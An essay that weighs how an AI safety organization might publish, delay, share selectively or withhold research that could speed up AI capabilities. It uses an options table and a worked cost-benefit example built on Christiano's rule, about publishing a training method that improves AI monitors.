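Matthew Petti argued in Reason in September 2026 that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. He thought a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its misuse. He objected to government restrictions, which go much further than one nonprofit keeping quiet about an old training method. But a company could easily cite capabilities risks as a reason to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders couldn't check whether that was the real reason.

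An organization can reduce this problem by separating what it knows about a model's risks from what it knows about building better models. *Real-World Gaps* proposes tiered access to company data, in which academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. A similar arrangement would let outsiders check a safety organization's findings without making its methods public.

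### Comparing the options

An organization has several choices between full openness and full secrecy.

| Option | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish as usual | Nothing | Any attention it draws to the method |
| Publish without promotion | Nothing from people who search, but fewer people come across it | Some safety researchers miss it too |
| Delay publication | Results and some evidence of interest, for a time | Others duplicate the work or make decisions without it |
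| Share with selected groups | Most details, if members keep their promises | Newcomers and critics are left out, and someone has to choose the members |
| Keep everything secret | Results, but not hiring, grants or staff moves | Recruits, funding, criticism and public accountability |

Publishing without promotion is the easiest option to try. An organization can post a paper without a press release or a social media thread, and can title it after the safety problem instead of the technique. The randomized trials of tweeting suggest that promotion brings a paper few extra citations, so skipping it should sacrifice little, but it should also do little to prevent the effect. An organization can also make its job advertisements less revealing by asking for experience in training large models and naming the technique only at the interview. The main drawback is that some unsuitable people will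 apply.

Delay suits results that others would soon find anyway. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021). Some AI safety researchers go further and keep an idea to themselves until somebody else publishes it. With a known method, an organization would wait until others had made it popular, when its own interest could no longer draw much attention to the method.

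Sharing research with selected groups keeps some of the benefits of criticism and collaboration. But it requires trust, and it becomes harder to sustain as the group grows and its members change jobs. Fission researchers couldn't maintain even a small international agreement in 1939.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a safety organization finds that an old training method helps it build better monitors for AI systems, and must decide whether to publish or keep quiet. In the earlier example, an organization's interest had a 10% chance of bringing adoption forward by six months, which brought AI milestones forward by about nine hours on average.

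Say that publishing would also advance safety research by two days, or 48 hours, because other teams could use the monitors and find their flaws. Christiano's rule subtracts X hours of safety progress for each hour of acceleration, so the value of publishing is

48 − 9X

This is positive as long as X is below about 5. Keeping quiet would probably not prevent all nine hours of acceleration. If rivals would learn half as much from the organization's hiring as from publication, keeping quiet would prevent only about four and a half hours, and publishing is better unless X exceeds about 11.

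Now suppose the organization has invented the method. Capabilities researchers can't already know about it, so publication is much more likely to cause early adoption, say with a 50% chance. It might also take others three years to find the method independently, instead of six months to take up an old one. These two changes multiply the acceleration by 5 × 6 = 30, to about 11 days, or 267 hours. Publishing is then worth

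48 − 267X

and is better than secrecy only if X is below about 0.2.

Even when a paper uses a known method, silence would again be better for any X above about 0.2 if hardly anyone in safety would use the paper and it advanced their work by only two hours. But an organization in that position has little to gain from publishing anyway. When the safety benefit is substantial, an organization should normally publish work that uses a known method, perhaps without much promotion.

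An organization can also discover something new about a method that is already public. Suppose it trains a large model and finds that the method, which does little for small models, makes large ones much more capable. This unpublished result would give capabilities researchers far better evidence of the method's value than the organization's interest alone. The organization could publish its monitors and hold back the measurements of general performance. Readers would be less likely to find the omission suspicious if the organization routinely left such measurements out.
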